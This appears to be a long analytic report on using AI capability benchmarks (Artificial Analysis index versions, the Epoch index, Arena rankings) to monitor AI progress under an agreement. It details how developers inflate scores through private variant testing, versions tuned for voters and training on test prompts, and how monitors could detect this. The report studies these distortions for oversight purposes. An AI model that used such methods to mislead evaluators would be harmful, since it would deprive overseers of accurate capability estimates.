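new score = 44 + 1.40 × (old score − 57)

| Model | Old score (4.1 or 4.1.1) | Actual score on 4.3 | Ratio link predicts | Straight line predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | 48.6 | 52.4 |
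| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | 46.3 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | 45.5 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | 42 | 42.5 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 53 | 36 | 40.9 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 38 | 40.1 | 37.0 |
| *GPT-6 Astra (left out of the fit)* | 61 | 53 | 47.1 | 49.6 |

The ratio link is typically off by about 3 points. It predicts too little for the strongest models and too much for the weakest, because the harder tests of version 4.3 spread the models' scores further apart. The straight line allows for this and cuts the typical error to about 2 points. It should not be used outside the range of the six models, because it predicts a negative score below about 26 points on the old scale.

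GPT-6 Astra is the better check because it played no part in the fit. The ratio link misses its actual score by almost 6 points, and the straight line misses it by more than 3. Part of the miss comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was new in version 4.3. Astra scored 59.1% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.9%, a gap worth 1.9 points on the index. Astra's lead over Sol, the most direct measure of how far OpenAI's frontier had moved, was about 2 points on version 4.1.1, 4 points on version 4.2 and 6 points on version 4.3, all within days of Astra's release. An analyst checking whether progress had sped up would have got a different answer from each version.

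The order of the models can also change between linked versions. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 scored one point higher than GPT-5.6 Luna on version 4.1.1 and two points lower on version 4.3. Converting the old scores with a ratio or a rising line cannot reproduce this reversal, because both keep the higher old score higher.

Converting scores to version 5.0 was even less reliable. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on version 4.3. The comparison table that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 models lists Astra at 57 and Fable 5.1 at 49 on version 5.0. A formula that uses only the old score must give both models the same new score, so it will be wrong by at least 4 points for at least one of them. A conversion based only on Mistral Large 4, whose score fell by about a third, would have predicted 36 for Astra.

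Terminal-Bench-Science accounts for 3 of the 8 points in the new gap. Astra scores 63.3% on its 70 tasks and Fable 5.1 scores 43.3%, according to DeepMind's table, and the test has a weight of 15% in the index. It is a matter of judgement whether this reflects a real difference that version 4.3 missed or just a change in how the index weights abilities. The new test is arguably more relevant to an agreement concerned with automated research, but in that case the body should follow the test directly, because the average obscures its result.

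Errors accumulate over several links, as they do between old and new models on Arena, and here they may well point in the same direction. The 2026 versions have steadily moved towards long tasks that use tools, so a developer that specialises in these will get too low a score at every link.

A monitoring body has two better options than a formula. The first is to follow the tests that two versions share. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, is part of both version 4.3 and version 5.0, and Astra's 59.1% and Fable 5.1's 52.0% are the same in both. The second is to have retired tests run on new models. Artificial Analysis keeps internal copies of the tests it has used, so it could in principle run a retired set on each new leading model for a few months after a change. This would give the most important models scores on both versions, at least until they saturate the old tests. The body would have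 to pay for these runs. Running the current index on the top model in November 2026 cost about $26 per task.

### One ability level from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes another route to a lasting scale. Its makers estimate a single ability level for each model from whatever tests the model has taken, currently drawing on 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method resembles item response theory, the statistics behind school examinations whose questions change every year while the scores stay comparable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that introduced it, places the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties on one scale. In the standard form of such a model, the score that a model of ability *C* should get on a test of difficulty *D* is

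expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* describes how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all known results together. If a hard new test arrives and every model scores 15% on it, the fit gives the test a high difficulty and leaves the models roughly where they were. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that overlap with both, as on Arena.

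Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, these two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. An error in the estimated distance between the two anchors has a larger effect on models further from them. If that distance is 5% too large, a model that should score 170 will appear about 1 point too low.

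Saturation also harms this index, though more slowly than it harms a plain average. In Epoch's current statistical model, results scatter around the expected score μ with a standard deviation of 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)), where σ is a constant for each test. With the S-shaped curve above, the information that one result gives about an AI model's ability is then roughly proportional to μ(1 − μ). A test on which the AI model scores 95% gives about a fifth as much information as one on which it scores 50%, and a test on which it scores 99% gives only 4% as much. Tests that are much too hard also give little information, for the same reason.

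Epoch AI's launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, called the index "saturation-proof". This is true of the scale, which has no maximum, but less true of the evidence behind a score. If models improve faster than hard tests are developed, the estimate for the newest model will rest on only a few tests and have a wider uncertainty interval, although this is the estimate a treaty body needs to be precise.

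Gaming is a harder problem, because the statistical model has no term for it. Suppose an AI model has taken ten equally informative tests, and its developer trained it on one of them, so that its result there corresponds to an ability 10 points too high. The estimate rises by only about 1 point, because the other nine results are accurate. If the developer did the same with all ten, the estimate would rise by 10 points and the fit would look normal. The index therefore limits the effect of an isolated case but gives little protection when most developers train on the tests. Held-out tests help here too, but only in proportion to their share of the information.

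There is also disagreement about whether one ability level is the right thing to estimate. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the Epoch index with the time horizons of METR, an organisation that measures how long a task, in human working time, AI models can complete. Progress by the same models looks like a shallow straight line on the first and a steep exponential on the second. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 index points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched, so a steady 15 points a year would mean horizons eight times as long every year. Epoch considers the absolute slope meaningless and treats only changes in the slope as a sign of faster or slower progress, which is probably the safest use for monitoring as well. A limit of "no more than 10 points a year" would be less precise than it sounds, because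 its meaning would depend on how points translate into the abilities that the parties fear.

Artificial Analysis introduced a similar measure, the Progress Index, alongside version 5 in autumn 2026. It is an item-response estimate across the company's own evaluations. datamager's reconstruction of the older versions goes further and freezes every score once it is published, so new tests never change past values. This stability is built into the method and is not evidence that the scores are accurate. A score that was wrong at first stays wrong. Epoch's joint fit can correct such mistakes, but old values may shift when new results come in or when Epoch revisits its anchors. A body that uses the Epoch index should therefore compare models only within one release.

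## Estimating how much private testing raised a score

Late in developing a new model, a developer usually has several candidate versions, each slightly better at different things. Arena lets developers enter these candidates before release. Each private variant appears under an anonymous label, collects votes like any other model and receives a score that only its developer sees. The developer can then release only the version with the highest score. The public ranking shows that version's score but not how many others were tested.

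A score chosen in this way tends to be too high, even if every vote was honest. If a developer enters ten identical copies of one model, their scores will differ by chance, and the copy with the luckiest votes will score highest. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) compares this to the "winner's curse" in oil lease auctions, where the winner is often the company that most overestimated the field. Ranking models by score creates the same bias even without private testing, because it favours models with lucky errors. If five equally good models lead a ranking and each score has a standard error of 6 points, the top score will on average be about 7 points too high. Private testing gives one developer extra chances at a lucky score, and outsiders don't know how many.

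### How researchers counted the variants

Most of what outsiders know about private testing comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which Singh, Nan and colleagues released in April 2025 and later presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They examined 2 million battles and 243 public models from 42 developers. They could not identify private variants from these records, because Arena removes those variants' battles from the data it releases.

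Singh and colleagues therefore collected 5,864 battles of their own between January and March 2025, about 150 a day, with a script that operated the website as a user would. The script asked both models who they were. Arena discards such conversations, so the question should not have affected the ranking. As a further precaution, the script then asked something both models would answer the same way, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie.

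*The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes 27 private variants on the main ranking to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 models, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. It found another 16 from Meta in about 500 further battles on Arena's ranking for models that read images. It could not attribute 14 of the anonymous models. The paper's conference abstract no longer names Meta, but adds that the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, in second place. Willison (2025) quotes Arena as saying that Meta had customised its Llama 4 entry to appeal to voters, which is a separate problem from selection.

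Private testing was already routine by then. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

Attributing models to companies is the weakest step, because it relies on the models' answers about who made them. A model trained on another company's outputs may name that company. In the researchers' own records, several of Arena's experimental routers (systems that pass a prompt on to other models) replied incorrectly that OpenAI or Google had made them.

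The figure of 27 could also overstate or understate how much selection took place. Meta was preparing more than one Llama 4 model, so the variants may not all have competed for the same place on the ranking. But the scraping sampled only 150 battles a day for three months, so it may have missed some variants. Singh and colleagues think they may have undercounted variants from developers that launched fewer models in that period.

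They also have a stake in the matter, since eight of the thirteen work at Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs, and Cohere enters its own models on Arena. They disclose that they began the study after noticing that their open-weight model Aya Expanse appeared in few battles. This stake is a good reason to check their framing and simulated figures, but it casts less doubt on the count, because Arena knows the true number and did not dispute it in a reply that disputed much else.

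LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the charge of favouritism. Singh and colleagues had described an unstated policy that let a few preferred companies test many variants, and had found no private variants from academic laboratories. LMArena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It added that Cohere itself had received nine pre-release tests since January 2025, two to three times as many as companies like OpenAI or xAI. It also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test several variants, which suggests the earlier wording was unclear on this.

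Some developers privately tested many variants and others tested none, so their published scores are inflated by different amounts. An analyst does not need to determine who knew what in order to estimate the inflation.

### Two small live tests

Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of other companies' variants, so they ran tests with Cohere's own models in March 2025. They entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1,052, with an interval of 21 to 22 points on either side, and the other 1,069, with 19 to 23 points. Four other models ranked between them.

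If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points for each score and about 15 for the difference between them. Two identical models would then show a gap of 17 points or more about a quarter of the time.

LMArena also said that the intervals overlap and the difference is expected noise. This is correct, so the test does not show any defect in how Arena calculates scores. But LMArena's point does not answer the objection, because a developer who enters several copies and publishes the best score is exploiting ordinary noise. With two copies and a standard error of 11 points, the better score will be about 6 points too high on average.

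In the other test, Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. One scored 1,097, with an interval of 25 to 29 points on either side, and the other scored 1,059, with an interval of 18 to 23 points. Nine models ranked between them. These intervals also overlap slightly, but the 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error. Two equally good models would show a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. Overlapping intervals therefore don't rule out a real difference between two scores.

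Subtracting the noise from this one gap leaves an estimated spread (standard deviation) of about 24 points between the true scores of variants of one model. A single pair is very weak evidence, and the real spread could be close to zero or several times larger. But the size of the gain from private testing depends heavily on this spread, and the pair is the only live evidence of it in the paper.

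### The simulation and Arena's reply

To estimate the gain from testing more variants, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of models with an average score of 1,200 and recorded the highest score as the number of variants rose from 0 to 50. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two different results. A summary box reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text and appendix report about 50 points for 20. One simulation cannot have produced both, because the gain has to rise with the number of variants.

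The figure in the box is probably left over from the first version. In a short technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena describes the original chart as showing a gain of 100 points after 20 variants, and objects that the simulation only drew numbers from a normal distribution and did not use the Bradley-Terry model. The revised text describes simulated battles and a Bradley-Terry fit. Analysts who use either figure should therefore use 50 points for 20 variants. The conference abstract does not give a simulated gain.

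Arena's main objection is that the result depends on a spread between variants that Singh and colleagues chose themselves. This is largely true of the revised simulation too. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated gain is proportional to the assumed spread. A gain of 50 points implies a spread of about 27 points, and a gain of 100 implies about 54. The appendix does state the assumption openly, and one of its examples uses a spread of 20 points.

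LMArena also separates two effects that the simulation combines, luck in the votes and real differences in popularity between variants. It considers only luck a bias, and a small one. Using its own data, LMArena estimated that luck adds about 11 points to the top score among 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, and argued that this gain falls to zero as new users vote. It argued that any larger gain has to come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

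Singh and colleagues accept the point about identical variants and derive the same result in their revised appendix. They consider the case unrealistic because real variants differ in their training data, settings and random starting points. The dispute is therefore about what to call the gain that remains after the effect of luck is removed.

### Working out the part that is luck

If all *N* variants have the same true score, the expected gain is

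gain from luck = standard error of one score × *m*(*N*)

where *m*(*N*) is the average highest value among *N* draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for 2 draws, 0.85 for 3, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

The 347/√*n* rule gives a standard error of 6.3 points at 3,000 votes, so the gain for 27 identical variants is about 13 points. At the minimum of 1,000 votes, the standard error is 11 points and the gain is 22.

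*The Leaderboard Illusion* approximates *m*(*N*) as √(2 ln *N*), which is accurate only for very large *N*. For 27 variants, the approximation gives 2.57 instead of 2.00. For 50 identical variants at 3,000 votes, it gives a gain of 17.7 points, while the exact value is 14.3. A simulation in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) supports the exact version. When a developer reported the best of several attempts on the same test data, the inflation grew from 1.5 percentage points with 3 attempts to 4.0 with 50. That ratio of 2.7 matches the exact values, while the approximation gives 1.9.

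Arena's 11 points is still a little below 14.3. Ties may explain the rest of the gap, since a tie moves a score less than a clear result does. If 30% of votes were ties, the standard error would be about a sixth smaller and the gain would be about 12 points. So the two sides differ by only a few points for identical variants.

The number of votes matters more than this difference. *Feedback on Figure 7* assumes at least 3,000 votes for each variant, but LMArena's longer reply says it had been announcing scores after 2,000. That would raise the gain for 27 variants from 13 to about 16 points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a median of 3,464 votes at launch, and with that number the formula gives a gain of 12 points. The same paper also reports much larger gains for 27 variants, of 32, 45 or 56 points depending on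 how the evaluation was set up. These come from a sample of only 4,676 battles, so each model had few votes and a large standard error. An analyst should not apply them to a score based on thousands of votes.

An error in the number of variants has less effect. If Meta had entered all 43 of its variants on the same ranking, the gain from luck would be 14 points instead of 13.

### When the variants really differ

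Now let the true scores of the variants have a spread of their own. The two sources of variation combine:

expected gain = *m*(*N*) × √(spread² + standard error²)

Luck accounts for a share of this gain equal to standard error² / (spread² + standard error²). With a spread of 20 points and 3,000 votes, the combined standard deviation is √(400 + 40), or 21 points. The expected gain for 27 variants is then 42 points, of which 40/440, or about 4 points, is luck.

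The table gives the same calculation for other cases, all with 27 variants. The gain is the difference between the published score and the true score of an average variant.

| Spread of true scores | Votes per variant | Expected gain | Due to luck | Left after many fresh votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| 0 | 3,000 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 24 | 7 | 17 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 46 | 11 | 35 |
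| 20 | 3,000 | 42 | 4 | 38 |

Luck matters less when the variants differ more, because the top-scoring variant is then usually one that voters really do prefer. So Arena is right that the bias from luck is modest, but a developer can still gain a lot from testing many variants, as Singh and colleagues argue. A developer whose models are on average 30 points weaker than a rival's would still finish about 12 points ahead if it entered 27 variants and the rival entered one. In a similar contest that Singh and colleagues simulated, the weaker family of models took the lead.

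Votes cast after release reflect only the chosen variant's real popularity, so they reduce the error from picking a lucky variant. How fast they do so depends on whether Arena keeps the earlier votes. If it calculates the score only from the new votes, the error disappears at once. If it combines the two, the error shrinks in proportion to the earlier votes' share of the total. In the example of 27 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the chosen variant's score starts 13 points too high. After another 2,000 votes it is still about 8 points too high, because 3,000 of its 5,000 votes are from before release. Reducing the error to 2 points would take about 16,000 new votes. LMArena's claim that the effect "quickly goes to zero" is therefore optimistic for a model with a few thousand votes.

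### Is the remainder capability?

In the last row of the table, a 38-point gain remains no matter how many people vote. A variant with that lead would win about 55% of battles against an average variant from the same batch. For someone choosing a chatbot, the gain is real, because users do prefer that version. Arena's defence is convincing for this purpose, and it would be odd to call a developer's choice of its most popular model a distortion.

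A monitoring body instead wants to know whether the developer's models have become better at the things an agreement covers, and variants of one model can differ in popularity without differing in those abilities. If the associations that Zilinskas and colleagues found in the French voting data are causal and hold on Arena, a variant one standard deviation above the others in both answer length and variety of vocabulary would gain about 41 points through its writing alone.

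Arena scores agree broadly with expert judgements, but this agreement comes mostly from comparing models of very different quality, such as a small model from 2023 and a leading one from 2026. It may not hold among variants of a single model, which are close in ability, so style can account for much more of the difference in their scores. If the correlation between popularity and ability among the variants were 0.3, the most popular of 27 would be only about 0.6 standard deviations above the average variant in ability, while the most able would be 2.0 above it. The 0.3 is illustrative, and only the developers have the data to estimate the real value.

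*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that preference rankings measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers, not how well the model does in long, consequential tasks. That is a fair warning about votes as evidence. But the argument rests largely on the findings of Singh and colleagues, so it is not separate evidence, and those findings do not rule out that the chosen variants were more capable than the others.

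Some of the remainder may also be real capability. Variants trained on different data or with different settings can differ in reasoning and accuracy as well as style, and users notice some of this. The best check is to run several variants of one model on tests that do not depend on votes. If the variant that scores highest on Arena also scores highest on held-out tests of coding or science, the gain is at least partly capability. The two Aya-Vision-32B versions provide weak evidence against a capability difference. They were 38 points apart on Arena, but each was slightly better on different groups of benchmarks.

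For someone tracking progress over several years, the timing of private testing matters as much as its size. Under the assumptions in the last row of the table, a developer that goes from testing one variant to 27 gains about 42 points once, and going from 27 to 50 adds only about 5 more. If a developer always tests a similar number of variants, its scores are inflated by a roughly constant amount, which cancels out when an analyst compares its successive models. The inflation is most misleading when a developer starts testing privately, because its first selected model may look like a sudden jump in progress, and when an analyst compares developers that test very different numbers of variants.

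### What the proposed remedies would change

Singh and colleagues want Arena to permanently publish the scores of all variants, including those never released, and to stop developers from withdrawing scores. They also want a public limit on how many private variants each developer can test at once, for example three, and disclosure of how many variants preceded each launch. Cohere repeats these proposals in its summary of the study.

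A limit of three would reduce the expected gain in the last row of the table from 42 points to about 18. But if the limit is three variants *at a time*, a developer can still test 27 in nine rounds. Elsewhere in the paper, the proposed limit applies to each model launch, which would prevent this if Arena could tell which variants belong to which launch. Singh and colleagues add that the limit should apply to the whole company and not to each type or size of model, because outsiders cannot check a model's type or size when the developer runs it on its own servers.

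In its 2025 reply, Arena promised to mark a model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 additional votes after release, if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The policy that LMArena (2025) published in September used the label "preliminary" and applied it to every model tested anonymously before release, but required "enough" votes instead of a set number.

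Arena's policy, updated on 30 April (Arena 2026), keeps these rules. Developers may still test as many variants as the system has capacity for, and may withdraw one before it has enough votes for a stable score. Arena shares the results privately with the developer and then removes the variant. Once Arena starts testing a public model, however, it will not stop, and it publishes the score whatever the result. Arena therefore already applies the principle that Singh and colleagues ask for, but only from the day a model is released.

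The 2026 policy also adds a route for models that appear on Arena shortly before general release. The developer must publicly promise that the model will be available within two weeks and confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model from the ranking until it has tested the public version.

These rules deal reasonably well with luck if "enough" votes means many thousands or if Arena discards the old votes, but the policy specifies neither. The rules do not reduce the remaining gain, which Arena does not consider a problem. Outsiders also cannot estimate that gain, because only the developer and Arena know the number of variants and their scores.

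Arena first responded publicly to the study by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, so nobody can simply report the highest score from testing. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that this doesn't address the central complaint, because a developer can still release whichever model scored highest. He asked for a footnote on the leading model stating how many variants its developer had tested and what the others had scored.

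There are also reasons to keep some private testing. Developers get early feedback from real users, and publishing every experiment would reveal their plans to competitors. Singh and colleagues accept that such testing has legitimate uses. A ban would also be easy to get around, since a company can pay its own panel of raters to imitate Arena's voters, then enter only the variant the panel likes best. Disclosing the number of variants tested on Arena would miss this outside testing too, so that number shows only the minimum amount of selection that took place.

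### What to ask for

Willison's footnote is close to what an analyst needs. An agreement could require developers to supply this information, because they receive the results of all their own tests. The request should cover the number of variants tested, each variant's score and vote count, and the votes cast after the chosen model's release.

The number of variants tested gives an upper limit on the expected gain from luck, whatever the spread between them. With 27 variants and 3,000 votes each, that limit is about 13 points. The request has to include variants that the developer withdrew early. A developer can search efficiently through many variants by dropping weak ones after a few hundred votes, and a count of completed tests would miss those.

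An analyst who has all the scores can estimate how much of the best one was luck. Suppose a developer reports 27 variants, each with 3,000 votes, with an average score of 1,400 and a standard deviation of 21 points, and the best scored 1,442. If noise has a standard deviation of 6.3 points, it accounts for about 40 of the total variance of 441, so about 91% of the variance reflects real differences. The corrected score of the best variant is 1,400 + 0.91 × 42, or about 1,438. About 4 points of its lead over the average were therefore luck, and the other 38 came from choosing what voters like. The analyst should report these two amounts separately and then look for a matching gain on tests that do not use votes.

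Votes cast after release need no such correction, so an analyst who has them can calculate a score from them alone. This score should be a little lower than the one from private testing. A drop of 30 points or more, with about 3,000 votes behind each score, would be hard to explain by chance. It would suggest that the voters or prompts had changed, or that the released model differed from the one tested privately.

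The developer's answers also need checking, and an analyst can do this with little effort using the researchers' scraping method. A sample of 150 battles in one day will almost certainly include a variant that appears in 5% of all battles. A variant that appears in only 0.5% has about a 53% chance of turning up on any one day, and is very unlikely to be missed over ten days of sampling. A developer could train its variants not to reveal who made them, but the website shows each variant's anonymous label after the vote, so an analyst can still count the labels and ask Arena to confirm how many belong to each developer.

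## Detecting models and votes prepared for the ranking

When a developer tests many private variants, as Meta did with 27, it picks among versions it has built anyway. It can also build a version just for the ranking or train on the ranking's questions. Anyone can cast votes in bad faith. Each of these methods can raise a score without a matching increase in what the developer's models can do. For a monitoring body, the most likely harm is a false alarm, in which a developer seems to have caught up with the frontier but has only learned what voters or graders reward.

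### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known tuned model, a version adjusted for a ranking and different from the one the public receives, came from Meta. In early April 2025 the company released Llama 4 Maverick, whose parameters anyone could download. Meta advertised an Arena score of 1,417, which ranked second, below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the same sentence, it credited the score to an "experimental chat version". According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers then found in Meta's fine print that this version was "optimized for conversationality" and was not the one released to the public.

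Interconnects' *Llama 4* reports that many people found that Maverick behaved drastically differently on Arena than at other providers, even with Meta's recommended system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation).

Within days, Arena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, including the prompts, both answers and the votes. In the accompanying statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model, and promised to change its own policies. The battles showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoji, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena also added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it stood 32nd by 12 April.

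Meta did not deny that it had entered a special version. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. He said users saw uneven quality because hosting services had not yet set the model up properly. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving on bad terms, but his account agrees with Meta's own fine print. It does not confirm the rumour about test questions.

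The fall from 2nd to 32nd place exaggerates the difference in ability between the two versions. The Decoder observed that score differences in that part of the ranking were often marginal, and that an older Qwen model ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's most widely used models at the time. Other measures put Maverick between the two ranks. The Artificial Analysis index gave it 50 points, the same as GPT-4o and three fewer than DeepSeek's V3, and Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models Epoch tracked when Maverick was released. An analyst who had looked at these results in the first week would have seen a decent model whose 2nd place in the Arena was not supported by the other measures.

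Arena's style correction would have helped less. It lowered Meta's experimental version only from second place to fifth. The correction adjusts for length and formatting, but Meta had presumably changed much else, including the tone. A small drop under style correction is therefore weak evidence that a model has not been tuned for voters.

### What Arena's rule covers

Arena's present policy requires a developer to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. This requirement applies only when Arena shows a model to the public shortly before its general release. Arena removes a model that turns out to be different, but the policy does not describe how Arena would detect a difference.

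Other models qualify because the public can already download them, reach them through an API or use them in a widely available service such as a chat app. If Arena had applied these conditions strictly, the experimental Maverick could not have entered, since Willison complained to The Verge that he couldn't use the model that had earned the score. Yet LMArena wrote later that April that it had always published results only for publicly available models. Either the policy was looser in practice or Arena believed that the experimental and public versions were the same.

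The current rules still allow developers to tune for the ranking in two ways. A developer may choose the system prompt under which Arena tests its public model, so the tested model can have the same parameters as the public one but be instructed to give the kind of answer voters like. A company can also put a chat-tuned version in its own app, which makes that version eligible, while selling businesses a different version through its API. Both versions would be public, so a monitoring body would have to find out which one the score applies to.

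### Testing whether two access points serve the same model

An outsider can check whether the model on Arena matches the public one by sending the same prompts to both and comparing the answers. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one model will rarely answer a question the same way twice, and the outsider has to compare sets of answers rather than individual ones.

The analyst first collects two batches of answers from the public access point to measure how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. The analyst then collects a third batch from Arena with the same prompts and, as far as possible, the same settings. If the Arena batch differs from the public batches far more than they differ from each other, the two access points are not serving the same thing. Useful measures include answer length, the share of answers that contain emoji or headers, and how often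 particular phrases appear.

A few dozen answers are enough to detect obvious tuning. Suppose 60% of a model's answers on Arena contain an emoji, but only 5% of its answers through the API do. With 50 answers from each source, the standard error of the difference is about 8 percentage points, and the 55-point gap is about seven times that. Detecting subtler tuning, such as a difference between 50% and 55%, requires roughly 1,600 answers from each source for the usual 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success.

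Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a formal test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing* and applied it to 31 commercial access points for Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those produced with Meta's published parameters. Providers often compress a model to run it more cheaply, and some make mistakes in setting it up. Al-Dahle's explanation for the uneven quality of Llama 4 was therefore plausible for the hosting services, but it cannot account for a version that Meta itself labelled experimental.

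A failed test is a reason to ask the developer for its settings and system prompt, because these can produce a difference by themselves. A passed test shows only that any difference is too small to detect with that number of answers. Open-weight models are the easiest to check, since an analyst can run the published parameters on a trusted computer without going through a provider. For closed models, it would help most if Arena released battles for every new leading model, as it did for Maverick. With a few hundred of them, anyone could send the same prompts to the public version and compare the answers.

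### Training on Arena's own conversations

Arena has no fixed list of questions to memorise, but a developer that runs its own API can keep every prompt its models receive in battles. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, developers whose models run on someone else's servers are often limited to public data, or may request 20% of the data from their own models' battles.

Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the Arena data from the number of battles its models had played, and the shares were very unequal. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Another 41 fully open-source models, whose developers also publish their training materials, together received 8.9%. This is partly because Arena shows some models more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day,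 while no model from the small company Reka exceeded 3.3%. Developers also receive data from private variants. When Cohere went from one variant to three for the study, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

LMArena objected that an earlier figure of 8.8% for open models left out open-weight models such as Llama, and gave its own figure of 40.9%. The two open groups in the revised paper add up to 38.6%, so little of that dispute remains. LMArena also explained that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience. This policy is reasonable for a product, but it gives the leading companies the most data to train on.

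Training on last month's Arena prompts can help a developer because some of them return. Among the prompts Cohere received, 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-copies. If a developer trained on all of the previous month's prompts and so won 70% of the battles on repeated prompts instead of 50%, its overall win rate would rise by 0.09 × 20, or 1.8 percentage points, worth about 12 Arena points. Arena's cap on votes for very common prompts should reduce this gain. The larger advantage is probably knowing what Arena's users tend to ask and which answers they prefer.

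Singh and colleagues tried to measure that advantage with a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere. They trained three versions of it for the same number of steps and varied only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's collection of instruction, mathematics, code and multilingual examples. They compared each version's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model of similar size, on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions that Arena's users had asked. GPT-4o picked the better answer to each question.

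| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the model improved on questions like Arena's but not more broadly.

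LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a static test of 500 items judged by a language model, with no human votes, so the gain is not evidence about the real Arena. Singh and colleagues had defended their choice of ArenaHard by citing the 98.6% correlation between its results and Arena's ranking. But that correlation, like Arena's agreement with expert raters, may not hold among versions of one model, and an AI judge may reward the habits such training teaches more than people would. Still, the gain is far too large to be noise, since the standard error of a win rate over 500 prompts is only about 2 percentage points.

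The experiment is also weaker evidence of overfitting than the paper suggests. A base model with no training on ordinary conversations answers them badly, so training it to answer them better is a real improvement for users. This kind of training usually changes multiple-choice knowledge little, whatever the examples are, so the flat MMLU score is unsurprising. Testing the model on unfamiliar conversations from outside Arena would have been a fairer check. The experiment still shows that a developer with plenty of Arena data can make a small model look much better on Arena-like questions within 1,300 training steps, with no gain in academic knowledge. How much a leading model would gain is unknown.

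### Public tests with known or wrong answers

The most direct way to detect training on a public test is to write a new, equally hard test and see which models do worse on it. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics questions. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and several families of models did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting. The public score was therefore least reliable for developers trying to catch up with the frontier, whose progress a treaty body may most want to judge.

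Flawed questions also distort scores. A recent example is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-level questions that appeared in 2025. That July, FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of them. FutureHouse relied partly on an AI agent to search the literature, so the exact share is open to dispute.

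The exam's selection method probably contributed to the errors. The exam included only questions that leading AI models had failed, and a model always fails a question when the answer key is wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key and models fail 20% of the sound ones. Of every 100 submissions, 5 flawed and 19 sound questions then pass the filter, so about 21% of the finished test is flawed. Any test limited to questions that current models fail has this weakness, unless experts check the answers afterwards.

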